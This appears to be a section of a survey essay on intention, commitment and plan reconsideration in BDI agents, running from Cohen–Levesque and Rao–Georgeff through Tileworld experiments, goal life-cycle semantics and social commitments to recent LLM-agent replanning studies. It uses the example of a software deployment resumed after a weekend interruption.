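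A false belief that it has succeeded can also lead an agent to drop an intention. Suppose the machine crashed while the deployment command was running, but the agent's notes read "deployed 2.3". The agent believes it has succeeded, so even a blind agent may stop. Rao and Georgeff rule out such cases only for a *competent* agent, whose beliefs are always true, and they admit that real agents often find this condition hard to meet. Another of their axioms makes every agent aware of each basic action it has done, but not of whether the action succeeded, and a crash can violate even this axiom. They also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intentional actions and preserves its beliefs about the outcome as it acts. An agent that compacts its transcript can't guarantee that it will preserve those beliefs.

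A single-minded agent drops its intention when it *no longer believes* that success is possible, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent must *believe that success is impossible* before it gives up. If the notes don't record whether the deployment server still exists, the agent may have no belief about whether it can succeed. In that case, a single-minded agent drops its intention and Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps it.

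Withdrawn permission is not an exit condition in any of the basic definitions, because a forbidden deployment is neither finished nor impossible. A designer has to add it, for example by making the intention relative to a condition *q* such as "the principal still wants this". The manager may still want version 2.3 live but have withdrawn approval until the security team has looked at it, so *q* should cover both wanting and permission.

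An escape condition is weaker than a veto. Under the relativised definition, the agent must keep its goal until it believes that *q* is false. After that, it may stop or continue, so forbidding the action once approval is withdrawn requires a separate rule.

The definition also frees the agent from its commitment only if it believes that *q* is false, so an agent that merely suspects the manager has changed their mind is still committed. This may be sensible when *q* concerns a customer's wishes, since a customer who is probably still waiting should probably get the release. When *q* concerns permission, a designer may want the opposite default, in which the agent acts only if it has good grounds to believe that the approval still stands. The agent could keep the intention while it checks.

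### Too stubborn or empty?

Munindar Singh thought that Cohen and Levesque's exit conditions were too strict. In his example from *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), Joe intends to go to Mars but changes his mind when he realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars, and he doesn't think it impossible to go. The escape condition doesn't obviously let him drop the intention either, because he wanted to go so that he would enter the history books as a pioneer, and he may still want that.

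The obvious repair is to loosen the conditions so that an agent could drop an intention when the result would come about without much effort, or when achieving it would take too many resources. Singh argues that this turns the theory into the maxim "intend something as long as it is useful to do so". Nobody would deny the maxim, but an agent that followed it would have to work out at every moment whether its intention was still useful, so the intention would no longer save it thought, which was the main reason for having one.

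This objection seems stronger against the loosened version than against the original. Finding out whether version 2.3 is already live takes a single query and doesn't require the agent to weigh the benefits of the release again. The original conditions therefore save thought, but they also produce the stubbornness that Singh objected to.

In his own proposal, an agent decides how much an intention is worth to it when it forms the intention, and that sets how much effort it is prepared to make. It reconsiders when it has put in well over that amount, or when it has tried every safe, low-effort method it knows. If a deployment is worth ten hours of work, two failed one-hour attempts are no reason to reconsider, but twenty hours of repairs are. This need not be the sunk-cost mistake, because past effort only determines when the agent reconsiders and doesn't have to count in favour of continuing.

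Singh also concludes that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. That seems to count against a mixed strategy that Rao and Georgeff found particularly interesting, in which an agent is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. But Singh's proposal gives an agent no reason to reconsider after a 64-hour interruption, because the agent spends no effort while its machine is off and so uses up none of its commitment.

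### Faults in the logic

Singh published a more technical critique in 1992. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out three of its objections and propose a fix for each.

The most serious problem concerns a theorem that links persistent goals to results. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent keeps a persistent goal forever. An agent can drop such a goal only by believing it achieved or impossible, so if it never believes the goal impossible, it must eventually believe it achieved. If it is also never wrong about whether the goal has been achieved, the goal will come true. This argument doesn't require the agent to do anything, so an agent could apparently acquire a thousand new customers just by persistently wanting them.

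Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents do not procrastinate forever. A committed agent must eventually form a plan that it believes will work and start to carry it out, unless events prevent this. Rao and Georgeff had noticed a similar weakness in their own 1991 theorems, some of which hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

Singh also showed that an agent in this theory cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is not yet true, and an agent that has just run a command cannot believe that it hasn't. This would be a problem for an agent that needs to repeat a failed deployment. Creel and his co-authors solve it by attaching an expected outcome to each action. A lumberjack can intend chop after chop because each is meant to cut deeper than the last, and an agent can intend to rerun a command to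 update a server that the first run missed.

The remaining objection is that an agent cannot pursue two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how to interleave all their steps. The fix is to distinguish weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention commits the agent to an outcome without a complete plan, while a strong intention comes with a plan the agent is about to carry out. A task waiting over a weekend fits the weak kind, because the agent can remain committed to deploying version 2.3 without having decided on Friday which server to update first on Monday.

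A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this always hurts, does not therefore intend to be in pain. Rao and Georgeff argue that Cohen and Levesque can avoid concluding otherwise only if the patient at some point stops believing that the filling will hurt. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent does not have to intend the side effects it expects from an intended action. If deploying logs customers out, an agent that also intended the logout might still log them out when it resumes, even after a colleague had found a way to deploy without doing so.

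Both theories still have the problem of *logical omniscience*, which means that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. A real agent that has resumed work might read that a software library is unsafe and have a file listing that library as part of version 2.3, but never conclude that version 2.3 is unsafe. Under either theory, the agent would believe this immediately.

Rao and Georgeff presented their strategies as only a partial account of rational agents. Their axioms govern how long an agent keeps an intention. They explicitly left out how agents form intentions and how they modify them when circumstances change, including by reconsideration. Researchers later used experiments to study how often an agent should check its intentions.

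### Keeping intentions consistent with new beliefs

Later theories address how the rest of an agent's plans should change when it learns something. Yoav Shoham proposed viewing beliefs and intentions as two databases that a planning program uses. The databases must stay consistent with each other, and much of the theory consists of rules for restoring consistency after a change. In this view, an intention is an action with a time attached, such as "deploy version 2.3 at 09:30 on Monday".

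Each action also has results, as well as preconditions that must hold for the agent to perform it. An agent may not intend an action while believing that its preconditions will fail, but it may rely on the results of its intended actions when it plans further ones. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham developed formal rules for revising the belief and intention databases together. When the agent learns a new fact, it first revises its beliefs and then drops any intentions that no longer fit them. It must also drop any beliefs that depended on the success of those intentions.

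Suppose the agent intends to deploy version 2.3 at 09:30 and to email customers at 10:00 that it is live. The designer has made "version 2.3 has no known flaw" a precondition of deploying. At 09:05 the agent reads about the flaw, so it drops the deployment and no longer expects version 2.3 to be live at 10:00. Version 2.3 being live is a precondition of the email, so the agent drops the email too. The commitment strategies in the table would have allowed the flawed deployment, and they have no comparable way to trace its effects on other plans.

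A designer can treat approval the same way, by making "the approval still stands" a precondition. The agent would then drop its intention to deploy if it learned that the manager had withdrawn approval. But consistency only requires that the precondition could be true given what the agent believes. If the manager withdrew approval on Saturday and the agent hasn't heard, its databases are still consistent, and it still intends to deploy.

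Marc van Zee and colleagues built on this work and describe an intention as a commitment towards *time*. In their account, an agent stays committed to its intended actions as long as it can still consistently expect to carry them out with their preconditions met. Attaching times to intentions helps after an interruption. Cohen and Levesque's goal that version 2.3 be live "at some point" is still open on Monday, but an intention to deploy at 17:30 on Friday is out of date by then, and an agent with a clock can see that it needs a new decision before it deploys.

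An agent can also drop an intention because of a mistaken belief. If a network fault keeps the deployment server from responding on Monday, the agent might conclude that it can never deploy. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that an agent never changes its mind about impossibility, so their agent would not return to the task when the network recovered. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* relaxes that assumption. Its agents adopt a goal when someone requests it, and remain committed unless the requester cancels or they come to believe the goal is impossible. If an agent later decides that it was wrong about this, it may adopt the goal again. To do that after a restart, it needs a record of both the original request and its decision to give up.

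## How often should an agent reconsider its plans?

The formal theories specify what an agent must believe before it may drop an intention, but not how often it should look for such evidence or reconsider, both of which take time. From the late 1980s, researchers designed rules for when an agent should reconsider and tested some of them in simulated worlds. They assumed the agent would run without a break, so their rules can go wrong for one that has been off for a weekend.

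### Cheap tests and expensive thinking

In the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues, an agent gets new options from two components. One finds ways to carry out the agent's existing plans. The other, the *opportunity analyser*, proposes options when the agent perceives a change in its surroundings. A *compatibility filter* then checks whether each option fits the existing plans. The agent weighs the compatible options against one another and by default ignores the rest.

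A second test, the *filter override*, makes exceptions to that default. The designer lists conditions under which the agent should consider an option that conflicts with its plan. If an option meets one of them, the agent suspends the conflicting part of the plan and weighs it against the option. The agent may still keep the plan.

Suppose the agent plans to deploy version 2.3 at 09:30, and at 09:10 two options come up that conflict with this plan. The first is to run a routine disk clean-up on the same servers at 09:30. This meets none of the override's conditions, so the agent doesn't consider it further. The second is to hold the release because a new security bulletin names version 2.3. If the designer listed security bulletins as an override condition, the agent reconsiders the deployment.

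These tests have to cost much less than deliberation, because their purpose is to save some of it. Let *D* be the cost of deliberating about an option, *t* the cost of testing it first, and *f* the fraction of options that get through. Testing first costs *t* + *fD* per option on average, so it saves effort only if

t < (1 − f)D.

If deliberating about an option takes ten minutes and a filter lets through one option in ten, a one-minute filter cuts the average time per option to two minutes, but a nine-minute filter saves nothing. Bratman and his co-authors suggest that the compatibility filter could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a program can do quickly. They accept that a filter this simple may let through some options that conflict with existing plans and block some that don't.

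The override will make mistakes too. If it let an option through exactly when deliberating about it would lead to a worthwhile change, they point out, the agent could adopt every option that got through without deliberating.

They use the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, to illustrate the possible mistakes. Rosie has to fix a faulty screen, assumes the picture tube has burnt out, and takes a new one along.

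| What Rosie finds on arrival | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the comparison took longer than it was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the decision stayed the same |
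| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes, thinking would have changed nothing |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing is easy | Carries on | No, a quick comparison was worthwhile |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes, despite the worse tube |

Rosie can't tell in advance which row applies. If tubes are expensive, its designer might have it reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement turns up, and accept that this will sometimes waste time. Reducing fruitless deliberation leads to more missed opportunities, and vice versa. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

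After an interruption, the opportunity analyser is the weak point because it responds only to changes the agent perceives. The agent could still find Saturday's security flaw by comparing Monday's bulletins with the beliefs it stored on Friday, and the override would then work as designed. Otherwise the analyser never proposes holding the release, so the override has no option to test, however well it is tuned. Bratman and his co-authors list monitoring earlier plans against new beliefs among the problems their design leaves open.

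### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack, one of the designers, tested the idea with Marc Ringuette in 1990 in a simulated world called *Tileworld*. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. Cariani explains that the grid represented an office where a robot delivers messages. Pollack and Ringuette's override let the agent consider another hole if it was worth more than the current target by a set number of points.

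Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, removed the tiles, so that an agent scored simply by reaching a hole before it disappeared. They compared agents with fixed rules for when to replan. A *cautious* agent made a new plan after every step, another after every four steps, and a *bold* agent only after carrying out its whole plan. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the most it could have scored.

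A made-up example shows why boldness can help. Suppose the hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes four. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units, the four-step agent plans twice and arrives after 16, and the cautious agent plans eight times and arrives after 40. In a slow world, the hole will probably still be there and each new plan will mostly repeat the old one, so the bold agent did best in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments. In a fast world, the hole often disappears while the agent is on its way, and the bold agent keeps walking towards an empty square. Its performance fell relative to the others' as the world sped up.

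They also tried a bold agent that made a new plan as soon as its target vanished, which beat the more cautious agents at every speed. It spent time planning only when it knew its old plan had failed. It behaves much like Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, but has the advantage that it is certain to notice when success has become impossible.

That certainty came from the set-up, because Kinny and Georgeff's agents had perfect knowledge of the grid's current state without using any resources to get it. An interrupted agent loses this knowledge. In Tileworld it could recover it with a single look at the grid after restarting, but the agent that resumes on Monday has to make several separate queries, each of which uses resources. The experiments still support checking often whether a plan can succeed and deliberating rarely, but they don't show how often to check when checking uses resources.

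### Deliberation as an action with a price

Kinny and Georgeff's agents kept the same habit however the world behaved. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, wanted an agent to choose its own level of commitment as it ran. They started from a standard control loop for BDI agents:

1. Observe the world and update beliefs.
2. Call a function named *reconsider*, which returns true or false.
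3. If it returns true, generate options, choose intentions, and make a new plan if the old one no longer suits them.
4. Carry out the next action in the plan and go back to the first step.

For a cautious agent, *reconsider* always returns true. For a bold one, it returns false until the plan is finished.

After an interruption, the agent observes before it acts, but it tests whether its plan is still sound only if *reconsider* returns true. If the function returns false on Monday morning, the agent goes straight on to the action that was next on Friday. A designer could avoid this by making the function return true on the first pass after any interruption, or by moving the soundness test so that it runs on every pass.

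To decide what *reconsider* should return, Schut and Wooldridge borrowed an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action the agent could take. The agent always has a default action, here the next step of its plan. Deliberating is worth something if it leads to a better action than the default, but it uses up time:

net value of deliberating = expected improvement − cost of the time taken.

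The agent deliberates if the result is positive and otherwise carries on. Calculating the expected improvement exactly could take longer than deliberating, so the agent estimates it.

Under the formula, an interruption can change whether an agent should reconsider the Friday deployment. Suppose that reconsidering the release loses 2 units of value, mostly through delay, and that catching a relevant change would save 50. For an agent that watched all weekend, the earlier estimate of 1% gives reconsidering a net value of 0.01 × 50 − 2 = −1.5, so it should deploy. For an agent that was off, the estimate is 10% and the net value is 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3, so it should reconsider.

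For Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge reduced the formula to a comparison that an agent can make almost instantly. The agent keeps its plan if

distance to target < average distance / new holes.

"Average distance" is the agent's average distance from all the squares of the grid. "New holes" is an estimate of how many holes have appeared since the agent last deliberated. Cariani finds the same rule in a later paper (2004) by Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons.

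Suppose the target is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. After one new hole the right-hand side is 10/1 = 10, so the agent keeps going. After two it is 10/2 = 5, which is less than 6, so the agent reconsiders. The rule seems to make the agent reconsider too soon. On a square grid where an agent at the centre is 10 steps from the average square and can move diagonally, the nearest of four randomly placed holes will be about 6 steps away on average, not 10/4 = 2.5, so going after it would gain the agent almost nothing.

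Schut and Wooldridge tested the rule on a grid 20 squares wide, with runs of 15,000 time steps. Holes lasted 240 to 960 units of world time, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 units. When planning took no time, their adaptive agent did better than the bold and cautious agents at every speed. The bold agent beat the cautious one until the world moved about 28 times as fast as the agent. At that speed, a hole lasts roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's steps. They explain the bold agent's lead by the intuition that sticking to a plan is better in a stable world, but this doesn't explain why replanning would do any harm when it takes no time.

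As planning became slower, the adaptive agent's score came close to the bold agent's, but the adaptive agent took far fewer steps. It also became less committed to its plans, even though slower planning would seem to discourage making new ones. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change in the world while a slow agent is planning, so its plans go out of date sooner.

Their rule handles interruptions better than the earlier ones because the agent estimates the number of new holes from the world's usual rate of change, without having to see them. In their grid, a new hole appears every 150 units of world time on average, so an agent that has been off for 600 units expects four new holes and reconsiders a target 6 steps away. This works only if the agent measures the gap with a clock, because an agent that counts its own steps would conclude that no time had passed.

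The rule also ignores the chance that the current target has gone, counting only new holes, though a missing target is often the bigger worry after a long absence. In addition, Schut and Wooldridge told their agent how fast the world changed and kept that rate constant, whereas nobody could tell a deployment agent with similar confidence how often managers withdraw approvals at weekends.

### Cariani's objections and his alternative

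Cariani thinks all of these rules depend on the wrong things. Reconsidering after a fixed number of steps ignores what has changed. Comparing points does better, but it is too closely tied to one game. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible, has 99, and is on its way to a 5-point hole. If a 1-point hole opens beside it, the agent should take that one, but a rule that compares points would filter out the closer hole because it is worth fewer points.

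A more general rule could compare how desirable each option is overall. Cariani objects that working this out is most of what deliberation does, so the test would no longer be quick. He also sees no reason to base a rule on average distance divided by new holes, which ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how near they actually are. Finally, he doubts that the rule counts as *metareasoning*, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, since the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings. This last objection is mainly about terminology, since an agent can benefit from a simple test whether or not it counts as metareasoning.

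His own proposal breaks desirability into the features that contribute to it, which he calls *determinants*, and uses only those that the agent can know at little or no cost. A rival option triggers reconsideration if, for at least one such feature *i*,

dᵢ(rival) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ,

where *dᵢ* scores an option on that feature and *τᵢ* is a threshold set separately for each. The rival also has to answer the same question as the current plan, such as which hole to fill next.

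Suppose the agent is heading for a 7-point hole 10 steps away, and the thresholds are 1 point and 5 steps. A 9-point hole triggers reconsideration because it is worth 2 points more. A 2-point hole triggers it if it is one step away, and so 9 steps nearer, but not if it is 10 steps away. The agent may well decide to ignore the nearby 2-point hole after deliberating. Cariani expects such false alarms, since the test is only meant to predict roughly what the agent would conclude by deliberating. False alarms could become a nuisance if a designer lists many features, because almost any alternative will beat the current plan on one of them. Cariani has not tested the proposal in simulations, and he says that comparing it with the alternatives is urgent.

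In a deployment, the features might include known security flaws, the customer's wishes and the manager's approval. Cariani holds that a feature the agent doesn't know should have no influence on the test, because otherwise the agent would have to do too much research just to decide whether to think. This is reasonable for an agent that has been running all along, but after a weekend's interruption it means that nothing triggers reconsideration. If the agent treats Friday's stored values as known, every feature looks the same as before, and if it treats them as unknown, they drop out of the test.

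The agent can avoid this problem by refreshing the features that are easy to check before it runs the test. Cariani counts a reliable, easily obtained estimate as knowledge, so the result of a query to a public database of security flaws would qualify. The customer's change of mind, recorded only in a salesperson's inbox, probably would not. Features that are easy to check are not always important, and a designer who follows Cariani's rule has to find another way to learn about important features that are hard to check.

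The rule also needs a rival option to compare with the plan. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes a simulated robot that monitors the plan itself. The robot, Milou, collects potato crisps from two rooms in a factory and takes them to a laboratory. Its navigation system scores the current plan's *adequacy* from 0 to 1 ten times a second, and a fall in the score is one of the triggers for reconsidering. When Milou finds the main door to room A closed, the score drops to 0. The navigation system finds another route through a cluttered corridor, but that route scores only 0.2, so Milou reconsiders and goes to room B first. When it returns, the door is still closed and the score falls again, but Milou has nothing else to do first, so it keeps its intention and takes the corridor.

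Milou had gone back to the main door because its navigation system doesn't keep information about closed doors for long. This led to a detour on the second visit, but when Milou tried the door a third time, on the way to the laboratory, somebody had opened it. It may be better for an agent to let facts that change often expire than to remember them indefinitely. However, Milou's method has a drawback for a resuming agent, because the score falls only when the sensors detect the problem. Milou had to drive up to the door to learn that it was closed, but an agent should not have to start deploying version 2.3 to learn that it no longer has approval.

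### The same choice in language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents still have to choose between bold and cautious planning, and often do so without saying it. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts systems that write a full plan and change it when something goes wrong with systems that reason again at every step, and finds that nobody had studied the trade-off systematically. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control computers and robots, lists how long an agent should act before observing and replanning as an open question. Research on metareasoning has not settled it either. Most existing methods only control how long an agent thinks before it starts to act, according to Budd, Lacerda and Hawes in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*.

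Two recent experiments seem to give conflicting results about how often an agent should replan. *PilotRL* (2025) describes a small language model trained to update its plan at every step. On BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, updating only every five steps lowered the agent's success rate by 14.96%. The agent also took 24.5 steps per task, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two steps and fewer still when it updated every step. Replanning took extra computing but helped the agent avoid dead ends. The model's training may have contributed to these results, since it had learned to work with a new plan at each step.

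In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent that rarely replanned did about as well as agents that replanned far more often. The agent keeps beliefs about what its partner is doing and replans when it sees something that contradicts them. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1533, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1490. Rewards were similar for an agent that replanned whenever its partner finished something or picked up a relevant item (169 replans) and for one that asked a separate language model whether to replan (119 replans).

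The results are compatible if the schedule was the problem in the BabyAI test. An agent that updates every five steps can be stuck with a bad plan for up to four steps, even if it can see that the plan has failed. The agent with a partner can respond at once. Kinny and Georgeff found a similar effect in 1991, when their bold agent did better by reacting to a target's disappearance. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) adopts similar triggers from BDI designs, including new evidence, failed preconditions and excessive risk. Like the older triggers, these do not detect what happens during an interruption.

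Replanning also takes more computation the longer a language-model agent works. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the text an agent has to reread keeps growing as it accumulates recent actions, records of failures and messages from other agents. The paper's controller decides at each possible replanning point whether to call the planner, and limits the time and text that the call may use. By Monday, an agent with a long transcript may need a lot of computation to replan just when it has most reason to. Compacting the transcript reduces the computation but may remove facts the agent needs for replanning.

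An agent benefits from looking around before it replans. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) tested agents that planned a task on a website, explored the site, and then planned again. The second plans were less like human plans, and for plans in ordinary language the share of perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. But the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals with the new plans, presumably because these fitted the site better. An agent that resumed on Monday and replanned straight from its notes would miss that benefit.

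### When the gap itself is a reason

In Cariani's view, an agent should reconsider its plans when something changes, not just because time has passed. This suits an agent that has been watching for changes. But when an agent has just resumed, the length of the gap is often its best evidence of whether anything has changed, until it checks.

The deployment figures can be turned into a rule about how long a gap has to be. Assume that relevant changes arrive at a constant average rate *r*. The chance of at least one during a gap of *h* hours is then

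1 − e^(−rh).

A 10% chance of a relevant change over 64 hours corresponds to about one every 25 days. Reconsidering uses 2 units and saves 50 if there has been a change, so it is worthwhile once the chance of a change passes 2/50, or 4%, which happens after about 25 hours. After a one-hour restart the chance is under 0.2%, so the agent should carry on with its plan. If the harm from a missed change were ten times as great, the 25-hour limit would fall to about two and a half hours.

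The agent has to count time from its last check, not its last restart. Otherwise, an agent that restarts every hour would judge each gap too short to matter and never check, even though the chance of a change reaches 10% by Monday. Schut and Wooldridge's rule avoids this error because it counts the new holes since the last deliberation.

Assuming a constant rate of change is a simplification. Managers mostly change their minds during working hours, so a weekend may contain less change than its length suggests, and any figure for *r* will be partly a guess. An error in *r* matters less when checking has a low cost. If a database query has a cost of only 0.05 and would reveal the same change, it is worth making after a gap of about 36 minutes. If changes are ten times rarer than assumed, it is still worth making after about six hours.

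## How is a suspended intention kept and brought back?

Reconsideration rules govern when an agent rethinks a plan it is carrying out, but an agent can also suspend a task and return to it later. To do that well, it needs a record of where it stopped and what should prompt it to resume, and it may have to tell other people that the work has stopped. Researchers on BDI agents developed mechanisms for this, first for an agent's own goals and later for goals tied to promises. Designers of language-model agents took up a similar problem in 2026.

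### Putting a task on hold

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008), in *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, use the example of an assistant program that is booking conference travel for a user called Alice. It is waiting for quotes from her company's travel office and filling in the registration form when the money runs out. The agent then suspends the task in stages:

1. It pauses the goal and everything under it, so that no step runs while it works out what to do.
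2. It attaches a *reconsideration condition* to the goal, such as "funding has increased", which specifies when to look at the task again.
3. It works down from the goal through its plans, and runs any *suspend method* that the designer has written for a plan.

A suspend method can abort a plan that is easy to redo, let a quick one finish, or tell the travel office that the trip is on hold. The agent completes any action it has already started. It also stops waiting for the quotes, so their arrival won't restart the booking.

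When the reconsideration condition comes true, the agent by default resumes from where it stopped. Yet Thangarajah and colleagues argue for their design by saying that an agent should reconsider before it resumes, because other goals may now be more urgent or the user may no longer want the task done. A designer who agrees has to add this step.

By default, an agent resuming a plan checks only the plan's *in-conditions*, which must hold for as long as the plan runs. It doesn't recheck the *pre-conditions*, which must hold when the agent chooses the plan, because it has already made that choice. If an in-condition is false, the agent aborts the plan and looks for another way to reach the goal. An older system called JAM was stricter. It rechecked a goal's context on resuming and dropped the goal if the check failed.

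For the Friday deployment, a designer could enter "version 2.3 has no known flaw" as either a pre-condition or an in-condition. If it were a pre-condition, it would have passed on Friday and the resumed agent would not check it again. If it were an in-condition, the agent would test it on Monday before continuing. The same applies to "the approval still stands".

### The life cycle of a goal

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) turned these mechanisms into a full set of states and permitted moves between them. The table lists them for a goal of achieving something.

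| Operation | From | To | What the agent checks or cleans up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Pending | Active | The goal's context must be true |
| Suspend | Pending or Active | Suspended | Runs the suspend method, if there is one |
| Reconsider | Suspended | Pending | Aborts any plans left over from before |
| Reactivate | Suspended | Active | Runs the resume method, if there is one |
| Abort | Active or Suspended | Aborting, then ended | Runs the clean-up method |
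| Abort | Pending | Ended | Nothing, since no plan has started |
| Drop | Pending, Active or Suspended | Ended | Nothing |

A goal's *context* is the condition that must hold before the agent may take the goal up. Goals to maintain a condition, such as keeping a Mars rover's battery charged, have an extra state called Monitoring, in which the agent watches for problems. No operation applies to a goal in the Aborting state, so an agent that has begun to abandon a goal cannot reverse that decision during the clean-up.

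The table shows two ways back from Suspended. Under the formal rules, a goal that goes back through Pending must pass its original test again, becoming Active only if its context is true. Reactivating a suspended goal requires only that the agent has decided to do it, so the agent depends on its resume method to detect what has changed.

Suppose the manager tells the agent at 17:20 on Friday to hold the deployment until Monday at 09:00. The goal is Active, because the agent is already waiting for the test results. The agent stops waiting, records Monday at 09:00 as the reconsideration condition, and runs a suspend method that releases the maintenance slot it booked. If it learns on Monday that a colleague has already deployed version 2.3, it drops the goal because the goal has succeeded.

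Otherwise the agent has to choose between returning the goal to Pending and reactivating it. Suppose the goal's context is that version 2.3 has no known flaw and that the approval stands. If the agent has read about the flaw or the withdrawal and returns the goal to Pending, the goal stays there. If it reactivates the goal and nobody has written a resume method, the agent deploys. Neither option accounts for the customer's change of mind, because the context doesn't mention the customer. The agent would have to decide for itself to abort, and Harland and colleagues deliberately leave out how an agent makes such decisions. Like the earlier commitment strategies, their rules rely on the agent's beliefs, which may still date from Friday.

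The restart in the original example is a harder case because the agent crashes before it can run a suspend method, so the goal has no reconsideration condition. If the agent reloads its stored goals on Monday, this one is still marked Active, so the agent will pursue it. None of these articles covers this case, but a designer could have the agent mark every Active goal as Suspended when it starts up and send each one back through Pending.

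### Cleaning up after stopping

Suspending a task can leave requests pending with other people. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) describes an assistant helping Alice submit a paper. It has registered a paper number and asked her manager for clearance to publish. When Alice puts the paper on hold, the assistant cancels the clearance request so that her manager doesn't spend time on it. When she resumes, it sends a new request because her organisation's rules require one. If she later gives up on the conference, the assistant aborts the goal by cancelling the new request and telling the registry that the paper number is obsolete.

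None of this reverses what the agent has done. The manager has still read the first request, and the agent can only take further steps to make up for it. Dropping the goal would have skipped those steps, so Harland and colleagues recommend dropping a goal only in cases such as when it has succeeded or become irrelevant, or when there is an emergency.

When an agent aborts a task, it cleans up from the bottom up, because each task must wait for the tasks under it to finish their own clean-up. When it suspends a task, it works from the top down, because the method for the larger task may abort the smaller ones or let them finish.

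The clearance request suggests a cautious policy for the Friday deployment, in which the manager's approval ends when the agent suspends the task, and the agent must ask again before resuming. This would have prevented a deployment against the manager's wishes, but the agent would also have had to interrupt the manager after every brief pause.

### What agents owe each other

Alice's manager had only received a request. Someone who has received a promise has more at stake. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) argues that nobody can define such *social commitments* by what goes on inside one agent. A social commitment has a *debtor*, who owes something, and a *creditor*, who is owed it. It also belongs to a group whose norms apply and which can settle disputes between them.

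Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor will bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. In the deployment example, this might be

C(company, customer, fee paid, version 2.3 live by noon on Monday).

Until the customer pays, the commitment is *conditional*. Payment makes it *detached*, and from then on the company owes the release outright. The company, as debtor, can suspend the commitment and later reactivate it. It can also cancel the commitment, which ends it if it is conditional but violates it if it is detached. To get out of a detached commitment without violating it, the company needs the customer or, in Singh's version, the group to release it from the commitment.

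Agents can also transfer commitments. Singh lets a debtor delegate its role to another agent, and lets an authorised creditor assign its claim to someone else. In his lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) adds that the original debtor remains ultimately responsible after delegating. So an agent that passed the deployment to a colleague on Friday would still have to find out on Monday whether the colleague had done it.

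Telang and colleagues' rules for suspension favour the debtor, probably more than a real customer would accept. A missed deadline violates a commitment only if the commitment is detached at the time, and a suspended commitment is not. The company could suspend its commitment on Friday, let the deadline of noon on Monday pass, and not be in violation until it reactivated the commitment.

### When the goal and the promise come apart

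A goal is private to one agent, while both parties to a commitment keep a record of it. The goal and the commitment have separate life cycles, so one can end while the other continues. Telang and colleagues propose rules for making them consistent again, which an agent may follow or ignore.

Suppose the customer has paid and the agent's attempt to deploy fails. The failure ends the goal, but the company still owes the customer the release. One rule has the company look for another way to deliver. Another lets it give up and cancel, because accepting a penalty may be better for it than delivering, although cancelling violates the commitment.

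If the customer pays while the commitment is suspended, the company has achieved the goal for which it made the promise and has no further private reason to act. A rule therefore requires it to reactivate the commitment. If the customer releases the company, another rule requires it to drop the goal of deploying, so that it doesn't keep doing work it owes to no one, unless that goal also serves another commitment.

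Telang and colleagues prove that after any mismatch between goals and commitments, agents that follow the rules eventually reach a state in which the two match. They assume that agents deal with every goal and commitment sooner or later, and that none of them switches back and forth forever. The proof sets no limit on how long a mismatch can last. A match also doesn't mean that anyone has kept a promise, since an abandoned goal matches a violated commitment.

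An interruption also undermines the assumption that messages arrive at once and both parties always record the same state. If the customer releases the company from the commitment on Saturday, the customer's record shows it as ended, while the agent's still shows it as owed. On Monday the agent's goal matches its own record of the commitment, so no rule requires it to stop. The agent needs to compare records with the customer before the rules can help.

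### How people hold on to intentions

People also forget where they stopped. In 2003, Gregory Trafton, Erik Altmann and colleagues interrupted people working on a computer task, giving one group eight seconds' warning before each interruption and the other none. The warned group used the time to prepare and resumed the task faster, although the other group improved with practice. The eight seconds served as a suspend method, much like the warning that the coding agent mentioned earlier received before each reset.

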